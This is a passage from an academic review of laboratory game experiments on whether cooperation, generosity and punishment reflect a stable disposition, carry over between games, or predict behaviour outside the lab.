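### Keeping the payoffs and changing the task

Mullett and colleagues came close to such a test by giving the same people two tasks, each with three matching incentive structures. In a four-person public goods game, people stated how many of their 20 points they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. In the other task, they made simple choices between cooperating and defecting, some against three other people.

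The researchers chose the payoffs so that certain decisions in the two tasks had identical results. In the prisoner's dilemma version, if the other three players cooperated, a player who contributed all 20 points or chose "cooperate" left everyone with 28 points. A player who instead contributed only 5 points or chose "defect" got 37.75 points, and the others got 22.75 each. Someone who cared only about the payoffs should have made the same choice in both tasks.

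Of the 60 people who contributed all 20 points when the others did, 53% defected in the equivalent two-way choice. Across all the games, Mullett and colleagues count 28% of cases as unambiguous preference reversals. Careless answers don't seem to be the main reason, since excluding everyone who failed a comprehension or attention check lowered the figure only to 26%.

These reversals are evidence against a broad disposition, but they are equally evidence against the theory that payoffs alone determine behaviour, because the payoffs were the same. Some reversals are probably noise. Others may reflect how the task looked, since contributing to a pot may make people think about sharing, while a grid of payoffs may make them think about winning.

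The same figures also contain evidence of consistency. Of the 24 people who contributed 5 points or less in the public goods task, 87% defected in the two-way choice, compared with 53% of full contributors. In a regression on everyone's responses, people who contributed more were more likely to cooperate, although the regression left most of the variation in choices unexplained.

Mullett and colleagues tested whether people's rank order depended on incentives by comparing predictions within and between incentive structures. Contributions in the public goods version of the prisoner's dilemma predicted choices in the prisoner's dilemma no better than contributions in the public goods versions of chicken and the stag hunt did. If people had a separate habit for each structure, the matching version should have predicted better. The researchers take the result as evidence of a stable trait that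 affects how people apply whatever strategy they use in a task, much as a cautious person tends to be cautious both when choosing between gambles and when pricing them. The sample was small enough that the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for matching incentives.

Within the public goods task itself, all but 14 of the 114 people adjusted their contributions to the incentives. Nine of the 14 always matched the others exactly, and five never contributed anything. Some people who contributed nothing in the standard game were maximising their earnings, and they began contributing once it became profitable. Others still held back and seemed unwilling to put any money in the pot. An experimenter who used only the standard game would have called both groups free-riders and wrongly predicted how one of them would behave under different incentives.

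Baader and colleagues see no conflict between these findings and their own. In their view, a person classified as a conditional cooperator is someone whose concern for others exceeds the threshold in that particular game. The concern may carry over to another game, but the classification does not have to, because the threshold will be different. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two studies. But Baader and colleagues estimated people's concern within a single type of game and a single session, whereas Blanco and colleagues found that weights from one type of game predicted choices in other types poorly. People's concern for others may stay fairly stable as the payoffs of one game change, but differ in another type of game.

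### Does the shared part reach beyond the laboratory?

Even where behaviour in different games has something in common, it may reflect only a typical reaction to anonymous partners and free money. McAuliffe and his co-authors raised and tested this possibility. They fitted a bifactor model, which divides each decision into a general factor, factors specific to particular games, and noise. They defined the general factor by how people returned money in the trust game, so it also captured whatever the other two roles had in common with that decision. They then compared each participant's score on this factor with questionnaires about the participant's altruism, trust and trustworthiness, completed by the participant and up to five friends or relatives.

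Friends' reports are especially useful here because a person who shares money to impress the experimenter can't also change what their friends say. At least a week later, 200 of the 276 participants played the games again, and the researchers repeated the comparison with the new decisions.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with general factor, first session | Correlation with general factor, second session |
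|---|---|---|
| Altruism, own report | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism, friends' reports | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust, own report | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust, friends' reports | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, own report | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, friends' reports | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In the first session, every correlation except the one with self-reported trustworthiness was statistically significant, which is evidence that the general factor is more than a reaction to the laboratory. In the second session, only the correlation with friends' reports of trustworthiness was significant, and it became weak once the model accounted for what was specific to the dictator game.

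The second session weakens the case for carry-over less than a count of significant results suggests. Two of the six correlations hardly changed, and with 200 people the researchers had only an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. But the correlation with self-reported trust fell from 0.21 to nothing, which is too large a drop to explain by the smaller sample.

People's behaviour in each game was still quite stable between the sessions, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 once charitable giving is included. But in the second session it was less closely related to how they and their friends described them. Average giving in the dictator game also fell from 36% to 29%, and donations to charity fell from 54% of earnings to 38%. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that people had learned that nobody in the laboratory rewards a good reputation. If so, the games measure everyday cooperativeness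 best in people who are new to them, and poorly in experienced online participants, who supply much of the evidence for a cooperative phenotype.

Questionnaires only collect descriptions of behaviour, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) observed it directly in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions on different days. In the second session, participants played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. After the third, they left one at a time with £30 in notes and coins. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for help carrying boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research, depending on the day. The participants had no reason to connect the request with the games.

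Most decisions in the games correlated with each other, several at above 0.4, but they predicted almost nothing about what people did outside the games. Of 48 correlations between game decisions and responses to real requests, only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The correlations also switched between positive and negative without a clear pattern. The results were little better for people's reports of how often they had helped others in the past. Only three of the eight game decisions correlated significantly with these reports, and no correlation exceeded 0.2.

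The experiment's main weakness is that each person faced only one request, so only 44 to 73 people contributed usable data for each situation, and about half as many for some roles in the games. A test with 50 people would almost always detect a correlation of 0.5, but would detect one of 0.14 only about one time in six. Some requests were also less informative than others. For example, 88% of people agreed to carry the boxes, which left few refusals for any game to predict. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong link between games and everyday helping, but weak evidence against a modest one.

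Other research has found a similarly modest link. The final version of *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) added a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier work. Haesevoets and colleagues give its average correlation between games and field behaviour as 0.14. The average was 0.27 among papers that reported a significant correlation, but this is probably too high because selecting significant results favours studies that overestimated the link by chance.

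Supporters of a general disposition think a correlation of this size is compatible with their view. McAuliffe and colleagues argue that many things influence any single act, so two acts that share only a broad trait will usually correlate weakly. Researchers who want to measure a broad trait should therefore add up many acts, both in games and outside them, instead of comparing one game with one request on a university staircase.

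Haesevoets and colleagues tested this reply with 178 students, who played eight versions each of a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which people decide how much to take from a shared pool. The students also reported everyday behaviour such as giving blood, volunteering, donating, commuting and saving energy. Combining several trials strengthened the links with everyday behaviour clearly for the prisoner's dilemma and somewhat for the public goods game. Combining several kinds of everyday behaviour also strengthened them for both games. But the links for the commons dilemma stayed weak however many trials or behaviours the researchers combined. Noise in single decisions is therefore only part of the explanation, since averaging should have reduced it in all three games.

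The everyday behaviours were only loosely related to each other. Giving blood, for instance, correlated at 0.25 with volunteering and at 0.12 with donating money. No game could predict all of these behaviours well, because someone who is generous with time may not be generous with blood or money. These weak correlations make the games' poor predictions less surprising. They also weaken the case for one broad disposition, because prosocial behaviour is divided outside the laboratory much as it is inside. All the everyday measures were self-reports, so some of the correlations may come from people's image of themselves.

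Researchers also disagree about what the games ought to predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals that used such games. Thirty-four of them mentioned real situations to which their results might apply, covering 46 different settings, including bargaining within couples, tipping, taxation and health care. Without agreed predictions, a researcher can dismiss a missing correlation by saying that the game was never about that behaviour, or explain a surprising one with an analogy invented afterwards. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore listed the settings in which specialists expect each game to predict behaviour, so that researchers can choose the settings for future tests in advance.

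## The case that people carry over habits learned in earlier games

People who mostly deal with others they will meet again learn that cooperating usually benefits them. They may then keep cooperating with an anonymous stranger in a laboratory, where it doesn't. If so, the seemingly stable differences between people are partly habits that suited their past, and they would play differently if their past had been different.

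Researchers can test this idea with the random assignment described in the first section. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to training an artificial agent, because researchers change what people have experienced.

Experience could carry over by changing people's preferences, so that they care more or less about what others earn. It could also change their beliefs about what others will do, or leave them with a rule of thumb, such as "share", that they apply without checking whether it suits the new game. The dictator game helps to separate beliefs from the other two explanations, because the recipient makes no choice for the dictator to predict. Rules of thumb are harder to isolate, but they should have less influence on people who stop to think. David Rand and several co-authors make this prediction in their social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that behaviour that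 succeeds in daily life becomes automatic, and that people need deliberate thought to override it in unusual situations such as one-off anonymous games.

### Twenty minutes of cooperation or defection

Peysakhovich and Rand, two of the researchers behind the cooperative phenotype, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), they had 96 people play about 50 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, under rules that favored either cooperation or defection. In both versions, two cooperators earned 4 points each per round, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. In the version that favored cooperation, a lone defector earned 5, and each round had a 7 in 8 chance of leading to another with the same partner. In the other version, a lone defector earned 6, and the chance of another round was 1 in 8.

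Suppose the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. In the cooperative version, a player who betrays them gains 1 point immediately but loses 3 points in every later round. Seven more rounds follow on average, so the expected loss is 21 points. In the other version, betrayal gains 2 points, and only one-seventh of a round follows on average, so the expected loss is about 0.43 points. People learned to respond to these incentives, cooperating in about 71% of rounds in the first version and 15% in the second.

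Everyone then played four one-off games, without learning the result of one before playing the next. Cooperators had earned more in the first stage, so the researchers had given the other group a larger starting sum to keep wealth from explaining any difference in how the groups played.

| Decision in the one-off games | After learning to defect | After learning to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | 10% | 23% |
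| Public goods contribution | 26% | 40% |
| Share that trustees returned | 22% | 34% |
| Trustors who sent their money | 46% | 55% |
| Proposer's offer in the ultimatum game | 35% | 38% |

All of these differences except the one for trustors were statistically significant. The gap was smallest for ultimatum offers, which even a selfish player has good reason to make. Dictator gifts more than doubled. Trustors who had learned to cooperate also expected trustees to return more, 48 of 150 points compared with 33 in the other group. But beliefs about a partner's choices can't explain the dictator gifts.

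The laboratory result might still reflect beliefs about the recipients, who had just been through the same first stage, because people may be kinder to those they think are kind. To test this, Peysakhovich and Rand ran an online version in which 237 Americans played either with four partners who all used tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, or with four who always defected. The participants then divided 80 cents with someone they knew had taken no part in the earlier games. Those who had met tit-for-tat partners gave 27%, and the rest gave 17%. The online result also makes up for a statistical weakness in the laboratory experiment, which had only six sessions, each assigned as a whole to one version or the other. Even if the first stage had no effect, the three cooperative sessions would be the three most generous one time in 20.

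In the online version, people who had just met four relentless defectors may instead have taken their resentment out on a stranger. The researchers found little difference in mood between the groups in the laboratory, but they asked about mood only after the games. Gratitude seems a less likely explanation for the other group's generosity. In *Do good actions inspire good actions in others?*, Capraro and Marcelletti (2014) gave some participants money that came from another person's good deed, and found no significant rise in cooperation or altruism in four comparisons with 572 people. But that experiment involved a single kind act and didn't test the effect of being cheated.

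To test whether rules of thumb were involved, Peysakhovich and Rand gave the laboratory participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, two people's ages add up to 28 and one person is 20 years older than the other. Many people say the younger is 8, but the answer is 4. Among the 65 people who made at least one mistake, those from the cooperative version transferred about 16 percentage points more across the five decisions. Among the 31 who made none, the difference was about 3 points in the opposite direction and not significant.

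This fits the social heuristics hypothesis, and the pattern held when the researchers counted only tempting wrong answers. But the researchers didn't assign people to be reflective, and those who solve such puzzles may also know more about economic games or notice more readily that they should play a one-off game differently. The experiment also had no group that skipped the first stage, so it can't show whether learning to cooperate made people more generous or learning to defect made them less so.

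### Did people learn a norm or a rule of thumb?

In a second experiment with 122 new participants, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether the first stage also changed how people punish. Bystanders could spend up to 20 points to punish someone for how that person had treated another player, and each point took 5 from the person punished. The researchers' estimates imply that people who had played the cooperative version spent more on punishing complete selfishness than the other group did (about 9 points compared with 7), but less on punishing full cooperation (about 0.5 points compared with 1.5).

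Peysakhovich and Rand argue that a simple habit of cooperating could not produce this result, because people who cooperate more do not generally punish more. In their view, the participants had absorbed a norm about how people ought to behave, which made them willing to both follow and enforce it.

A year later, Rand and two other colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *From good institutions to good norms* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017). They had 516 online workers play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Some groups played without enforcement. In the others, each player faced a 5% to 20% chance of inspection each round, and anyone caught contributing less than the full 140 points lost 1.5 points for each point they had held back.

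Inspections raised average contributions from 46% to 83%, and a 5% chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20% chance. Even at 20%, contributing was not profitable, because each point held back gained the player 0.5 or 0.6 points, depending on the multiplier, while the expected fine was only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. So people were probably not just learning which choice earned them the most points. They may have taken the fines as a sign of what the experimenters expected, or as reassurance that others would contribute.

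People who had faced inspections in an earlier game later gave 32% of their money to someone new in a dictator game, compared with 25% for those who had not. More of them gave something, but those who gave did not give larger amounts. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that people already have an idea of the right amount, often half, and that enforcement affects whether they act on it.

Average spending on punishment hardly changed. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that the inspections taught people only a habit of giving, not a norm. If people had learned a norm, they should also have been angrier at selfishness and punished it more. A habit of giving would not have changed how much they punished, because nobody had rewarded punishment.

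The order of the later games may explain why the two papers disagree. When people played the punishment game first, those who had faced inspections spent 25% of their money on punishing and the others 29%, which was not a significant difference. When they played as dictator first, the figures were 32% and 20%. Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that people who have just kept the money for themselves feel hypocritical punishing someone else for doing the same. In the earlier experiment, participants always chose as dictator immediately before choosing as bystander, so the extra punishment there may have been a side effect of their own generosity. This seems the more likely explanation, but it rests largely on a difference between orders that was only just significant.

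It is less clear whether enforcement in the laboratory resembles law enforcement outside it. Stagnaro and colleagues also surveyed 2,412 Americans in two samples and found that people with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more in the dictator game. The standardised coefficient was about 0.08 in both samples, so confidence explained less than 1% of the variance in giving.

Engl and colleagues (2021) measured preferences and beliefs separately. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, they had people play two public goods games at once, one of which required a minimum contribution of 20 points. Contributions also rose in the game without the rule, because people became both keener to cooperate and more confident that others would. But they did not become more trusting in a later trust game. The increase came mostly from people contributing larger amounts,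 whereas in the dictator game of Stagnaro and colleagues it came from more people giving at all. Different kinds of enforcement may therefore have different lasting effects, even when both raise average generosity.

### Why habits spread from predictable games

People often deal with several others at once under different incentives. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010) had students play two games side by side, each with a different partner, for at least 200 rounds. Other students played only one game. The table shows one player's earnings from choosing C or S, where S means selfish.

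| Game | Both choose C | Chooses C alone | Chooses S alone | Both choose S | Outcome entropy when played alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 7 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1.68 |
| Strong alternation | 7 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 1.68 |
| Weak alternation | 7 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 1.98 |

In the alternation games, partners do best by taking turns being selfish. Each then averages 9 points per round in the strong version and 7.5 in the weak one, compared with 7 if both always choose C.

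Outcome entropy measures how much the results of a game vary:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of rounds that end in each of the four possible outcomes. Entropy is 0 if every round ends in the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. In the self-interest game, nearly every round ended with both players choosing S. In the weak alternation game, some pairs took turns, some cooperated, and one never settled on anything.

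Bednar and colleagues predicted that habits would spread from games with low entropy to games with high entropy. They build on the idea that analysing a game takes effort, so people reuse a way of playing they already know. In a game with one obviously best choice, players find it quickly, repeat it hundreds of times and lose money whenever they depart from it, so habits from other games have little influence. In a game with several reasonable ways to play, they are less sure what to do, and a familiar routine is more useful.

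The results mostly followed this pattern. Players of the weak alternation game cooperated with each other in 31% of rounds if their other game was the prisoner's dilemma, but in 11% if it was strong alternation. They took turns in 18% of rounds if the other game was the prisoner's dilemma and 37% if it was strong alternation. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defected in 46% of rounds when the other game was self-interest, compared with 23% when it was strong alternation. Play in the self-interest game hardly changed whatever the other game was.

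Fatigue can't explain why self-interest went with more defection than strong alternation did. Playing two games is tiring, and tired people might fall back on the selfish choice, but self-interest was the easiest game to play. The evidence is still not strong, because each pairing compared here had only six independent groups, and the only difference between pairings that was significant at the 5% level was in cooperation in weak alternation.

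If the extra defection in the prisoner's dilemma is real, it shows how a habit can carry over without the aim it served. In the self-interest game, choosing S gives both partners their highest possible earnings. A player who had learned to look for the best joint result would choose S there and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The players who defected seem to have kept either the choice itself or a rule such as "take whatever pays me most". However, the design can't rule out that they defected because they expected their partners to defect, since everyone in a group played the same two games and could reasonably expect their partners to have picked up the same habits.

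Entropy is also an imperfect measure of predictability. Partners who take turns perfectly know what will happen next, but their entropy is 1 because two outcomes are equally common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the entropy of individual pairs ranged from 0.08 to 1.90, so part of the overall figure reflects pairs settling on different outcomes. A more direct measure is how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperation is worth the risk. *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Chang, 2024) compared two repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a player should cooperate if the chance that the partner will cooperate until betrayed is above 16% in the easier game and 81% in the harder one. The paper reports that cooperation spread from the easier game to the harder one, and that starting with the harder game did not reduce cooperation in the easier one.

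When people start two games together, it is hard to tell which one influences the other. Liu, Bednar and colleagues (2018) solved this problem in *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* by starting one game before the other. Participants played one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one partner and continued the old game with the other. When the games were the prisoner's dilemma and an alternation game, people applied strategies from the old game to the new one.

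The self-interest game had a different effect this time. People who played it as either their old or their new game reached the best joint outcome in the other game more often than the comparison groups did. Liu and colleagues attribute part of their results to mental effort, and an easy game may leave more attention for a difficult one. An easy selfish game could both encourage selfish habits and free people to work out how to cooperate, and the two experiments don't show when one effect will outweigh the other. The later experiment also can't fully separate habits from beliefs, because people who play 100 rounds with a partner learn what to expect from that partner in particular.

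### When a second game lowers cooperation from the start

One game can affect play in another without a learned habit being the cause. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) had 316 students in the United Kingdom play repeated games in which they could give up 2 points so that a partner received 4 points in the high-benefit game or 3 in the low-benefit game. Some students played only one of the games, while others played both at once, either with the same partner or with two different partners.

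| Cooperation rate | One game only | Both games, same partner | Both games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-benefit game | 79% | 61% | 62% |
| Low-benefit game | 70% | 54% | 52% |

The gap already existed in the first round, before anyone had learned anything they could carry over. The researchers suggest that people see playing two games as a different kind of task from playing one. Divided attention or confusion may also contribute, but the researchers didn't test for either.

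After the first round, students' choices in one game depended more on what had happened in the other when they played both with the same partner. In the high-benefit game, they cooperated 91% of the time if that partner had just cooperated in both games, and 65% if the partner had cooperated only in the high-benefit game. With a different partner in each game, the figures were 86% and 84%. The regression estimates for the low-benefit game imply a drop from 88% to 45% with the same partner and from 82% to 72% with different partners, although the evidence for the second drop is weak.

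People therefore connected the two games mainly when they could respond to the same person in both, which looks more like retaliation than habit. Rossetti and colleagues had found in computer simulations that connecting games this way should help cooperation, because a player can threaten to defect in both at once. The students who played two games did connect them, but they cooperated less than those who played only one.

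### Does competition make people less cooperative?

Competition might teach people to see others as rivals. Cason and Gangadharan (2013), in *Cooperation Spillovers and Price Competition in Experimental Markets*, gave sellers the chance to fund a joint research project that would cut their costs. Participants usually cooperated, but less often if they also competed with each other in a market. Letting them communicate increased cooperation, especially when the market was present.

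Sellers competed during the project, not just before it, so this often-cited example of a negative spillover may instead be a response to their rivalry at the time, since price competition could pass the project's savings on to buyers. The researchers also found no evidence that cooperating on the project led sellers to collude on prices.

*Market Interaction and Efficient Cooperation* is a better test of earlier experience because the market came before the social dilemma. It reports that pairs who had competed in the same market earned less together in the dilemma, whether they had won or lost. Market winners did better only with partners who had not shared their market experience. If competition had taught people a general habit of selfishness, they should have shown it with new partners too. The result fits better with a change in how they saw particular people.

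Other experiments have had mixed results. In one by Savikhin and Sheremeta, cited by Bednar and colleagues, people played a public goods game and a competitive lottery at the same time. The lottery did not reduce their contributions, but cooperation in the public goods game reduced overbidding in the lottery. Herz and Taubinsky (2013), cited by Peysakhovich and Rand, found that experience of strongly competitive markets made people care much less about fairness in the ultimatum game, and that this effect persisted.

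### How long do the effects last?

Most of these experiments measured later behaviour within minutes, and Peysakhovich and Rand did not test how long their effect lasted. They point to two earlier experiments in which people moved from repeated prisoner's dilemmas that could sustain cooperation to ones that could not. Cooperation fell sharply at the switch, though it was still somewhat higher in people's first decision under the new rules than it was soon afterwards. Stagnaro and colleagues describe a similar result from a public goods game, where contributions stayed high only briefly after the experimenters removed penalties.

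Whether people were first rewarded or punished may affect how long they keep cooperating. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, temporarily rewarded or punished people in a public goods game. Contributions did not immediately return to their usual level when the incentives ended, and rewards had much more persistent effects than sanctions. The researchers suggest that people were still reciprocating. Because the game stayed the same, this is evidence that cooperation can outlast an incentive, but not that it carries over to a different task.

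Chang reports that cooperation learned in the easier prisoner's dilemma persisted for a long time in the harder one. But only 16 people played the games in each order, and the 2024 draft gives no cooperation rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. Chang also cites an experiment by Duffy and Fehr (2018) that found no spillover between repeated stag hunts and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. McAuliffe and colleagues saw dictator giving drop between sessions at least a week apart. This could be a lasting effect of anonymous play, but people may also have cared less about a task they had already done.

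Peysakhovich and Rand argue that even short-lived spillovers can matter, because outside the laboratory people return every day to the same workplaces and institutions, which keep reinforcing the habits they reward.

A brief effect can also have lasting consequences if the next game has more than one stable outcome. In the stag hunt from the first section, a player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p expects 7p + (1 − p) from cooperating and 5p + 3(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above one half. If a cooperative first game raises both players' estimates of p from 45% to 55%, they both cooperate. Each sees the other do so, and neither has a reason to stop, even after the first game's effect has faded. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the same increase in p gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate.

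## Whether punishing belongs to the same disposition

In the original research on the cooperative phenotype, decisions to punish formed a separate group from decisions to give and cooperate, and the New Zealand replication found the same split. Punishing might have been expected to come from the same disposition, because someone who pays to punish a cheat gives up money, as a cooperator does, and other people benefit if the cheat behaves better afterwards. The split is a problem for strong reciprocity, an influential theory of human cooperation, which predicts that the same people will both cooperate and punish.

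### What strong reciprocity predicts

A strong reciprocator rewards kindness and punishes unkindness even when this costs money and can bring no later benefit. In *Reciprocity*, Guala contrasts this with weak reciprocity, in which people cooperate because long-term relationships benefit them, and deter free-riders by methods that require little sacrifice. Weak reciprocity gives nobody a reason to refuse 2 coins out of 10 from a stranger they will never meet again. Many people do refuse, and supporters of strong reciprocity count these refusals as important evidence for their view.

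Refusals of low offers support the theory only if they come from the same preference for fairness that leads people to repay kindness. In that case, people who refuse low offers should return more than others as trustees, and should cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when they expect their partner to cooperate. If they want fair outcomes even when they have no kindness to repay, they should also share more as dictators. When they punish, they should target selfish players rather than generous ones.

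Unlike strong reciprocity, Fehr and Schmidt's model allows for a person who feels a lot of envy and very little guilt, and so refuses low offers but shares little.

### Why people refuse unfair offers

Yamagishi and colleagues tested the theory in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (2012). In a series of experiments, they compared people's refusals in the ultimatum game with their choices in the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The tendency to refuse unfair offers did not correlate with any of the prosocial behaviours in the other games. Trustees who repaid trust generously were no more likely than others to refuse a bad offer. This result is the most damaging to the theory because it directly compares the two halves of reciprocity, rewarding good treatment and punishing bad treatment.

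Noise in the other games is unlikely to explain the lack of correlation with refusals, because prosocial choices in such games correlated well with each other in Yamagishi's Tokyo research, though refusals may be noisier.

Yamagishi and colleagues propose that people refuse unfair offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them. On this account, accepting 1 coin out of 10 lets the proposer treat the responder as inferior, and refusing prevents that. A generous person and a selfish one could resent such treatment equally, which would explain the missing correlations. The researchers' evidence comes from questions they asked after the experiments, but people may not know why they refused, or may prefer to give a dignified reason rather than a petty one.

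Better evidence comes from a variant called the impunity game, in which a refusal costs the responder the offer but lets the proposer keep their share. Suppose the proposer offers 2 coins out of 10. As with the earlier offer of £4 out of £20, a responder whose envy weight α is above 1/3 refuses in the standard game. In the impunity game, refusing leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with 8, so the comparison is

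accept: 2 − 6α  refuse: 0 − 8α

Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, however envious the responder is. Refusing doesn't punish the proposer either.

*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, where refusing does not reduce the proposer's payoff, compared with 60–70% in the standard game. The rate was similar in a private version, where refusing could not even show the proposer that the responder was angry. If the people who refuse in the impunity game would also refuse in the standard one, they make up 43–67% of those who refuse in the standard game, so a researcher who counts every refusal as punishment is including many people who would have refused even if they could not punish the proposer.

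The remaining refusers seem to care about what their refusal does to the proposer or what others learn from it. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* also found refusals in private, but significantly more in public, and attributes the difference partly to deliberate thought about consequences. To test strong reciprocity properly, researchers would need to identify people who refuse only when refusing costs the proposer money, and see whether they are the ones who repay trust.

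Generosity outside the laboratory doesn't predict refusals either. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (*Is costly punishment altruistic?*, 2016) compared adults who had shown extraordinary altruism in real life with a control group, and found that the altruists punished unfair offers no more often. People who rated themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire did punish more, but the altruists and the controls had scored about the same on it.

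### Punishing the people who contribute most

Refusing a low offer harms someone who behaved unfairly, but in a public goods game with punishment, people can also pay to harm those who contributed generously, and many do. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds in which each member received 20 tokens and every token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. They also played ten rounds in which each member could see everyone's contributions and then spend up to 10 tokens on punishing each of the others. Every token spent took 3 from the person punished.

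The researchers define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It occurred in every city, but the amount varied enormously, whereas punishment of people who contributed less than the punisher differed only slightly between cities. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the three cities with the least antisocial punishment and the three with the most.

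| City | Antisocial punishment | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Low | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | Low | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | Low | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | High | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | High | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | High | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across all 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions in the punishment rounds was −0.90. Selfishness does not seem to explain this, because without punishment (third column), students in the three cities with the most antisocial punishment contributed slightly more, on average, than those in the three with the least. The cities differed mainly once people could punish each other. But students in cities with more antisocial punishment contributed less even in the first punishment round, before anyone had been able to punish. Perhaps they already expected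 standing out to be risky.

Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment. People who had been punished in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, and high contributors were natural targets because they are the most likely to punish free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people want to have more than others. Spending 1 token to destroy 3 improves the punisher's position relative to the target by 2, whatever the target has done. Others may dislike a high contributor for making them look bad, or may punish someone who contributed the same amount as they did, hoping that both will contribute more. This last motive is prosocial, although the researchers classify the punishment as antisocial.

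Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. But these comparisons between societies can't establish whether the individuals who punish cooperators are uncooperative themselves. The definition of antisocial punishment also complicates comparisons between individuals, because any punishment by a person who contributes nothing counts as antisocial, since nobody can contribute less.

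### Generosity and punishment in the same people

A US survey avoids this difficulty by asking people to punish as bystanders. In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured 21 kinds of economic behaviour in a representative sample of 1,000 adults, who played for points they could exchange for money or prizes. Participants saw a trust game in which the trustor had sent everything and the trustee had returned nothing. They received one stock of points to spend on punishing the selfish trustee and another to spend on punishing the generous trustor. They also played a dictator game and both roles of a trust game.

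| Other behaviour of the same person | Correlation with punishing the selfish trustee | Correlation with punishing the generous trustor |
|---|---|---|
| Giving as dictator | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sending money as trustor | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Returning money after the largest transfer | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Returning money after the smallest transfer | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Paying to avoid having more than someone else | −0.04 | −0.20 |
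| Paying to avoid having less than someone else | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Punishing the other player | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Giving, trusting and returning money formed a clear generosity cluster, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. Punishing a selfish trustee and punishing a generous trustor formed a second cluster, which was almost unrelated to the first. About two-thirds of people punished the trustee and a third punished the trustor, and almost everyone who punished the trustor also punished the trustee.

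Noise cannot explain the gap between the clusters. Chapman and colleagues measured punishment, giving and trust only once each, so these correlations are probably a little too low. But if the errors in the two punishment decisions were independent, the correlation of 0.43 between the decisions implies that their reliability was at least about 0.43. With reliabilities of 0.43 for punishment and 0.75 for trust, the correction from the first section raises the correlation between them from 0.07 to only 0.12. The errors may not have been independent, however, since someone who thought the task required them to spend their points would have punished both players.

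The data also raise doubts about the positive half of strong reciprocity. Trustees returned an average of 39% of what they could after the largest possible transfer and 42% after the smallest. Those who returned a lot in one case nearly always did so in the other. This pattern looks more like steady generosity than repayment of kindness.

People who punished the generous trustor tended to dislike having less than others and to be less bothered by having more, which fits the competitive motive that Herrmann and colleagues describe. Punishers were also less patient about money and scored lower on tests of cognitive ability. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* similarly reports that impatience predicts spiteful behaviour in the ultimatum game. Some punishment may be impulsive, although a correlation with patience doesn't prove it.

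### How defenders of strong reciprocity can reply

In the American survey, punishment by bystanders was just as unrelated to generosity as ultimatum refusals were in Yamagishi's experiments. Defenders of the theory can argue that refusals are a poor test of it, because a responder is the victim and may punish out of hurt pride, whereas a bystander who pays to punish has suffered nothing and more obviously acts on principle. This is a good reply to Yamagishi's experiments, but it doesn't account for the survey result. Yamagishi's explanation in terms of status doesn't cover bystanders either, because nobody has treated them as inferior.

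Another possible reply is that bystanders who punish are a mixture of fair-minded people, who punish only the selfish, and spiteful people, who punish anyone. If the first group is generous and the second is mean, they could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. The published correlations allow a rough check. Take each person's spending on punishing the selfish trustee, subtract their spending on punishing the generous trustor, with both on a standardised scale, and the result measures how selective they are. Its correlation with generosity is

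(r₁ − r₂) / √(2 × (1 − 0.43))

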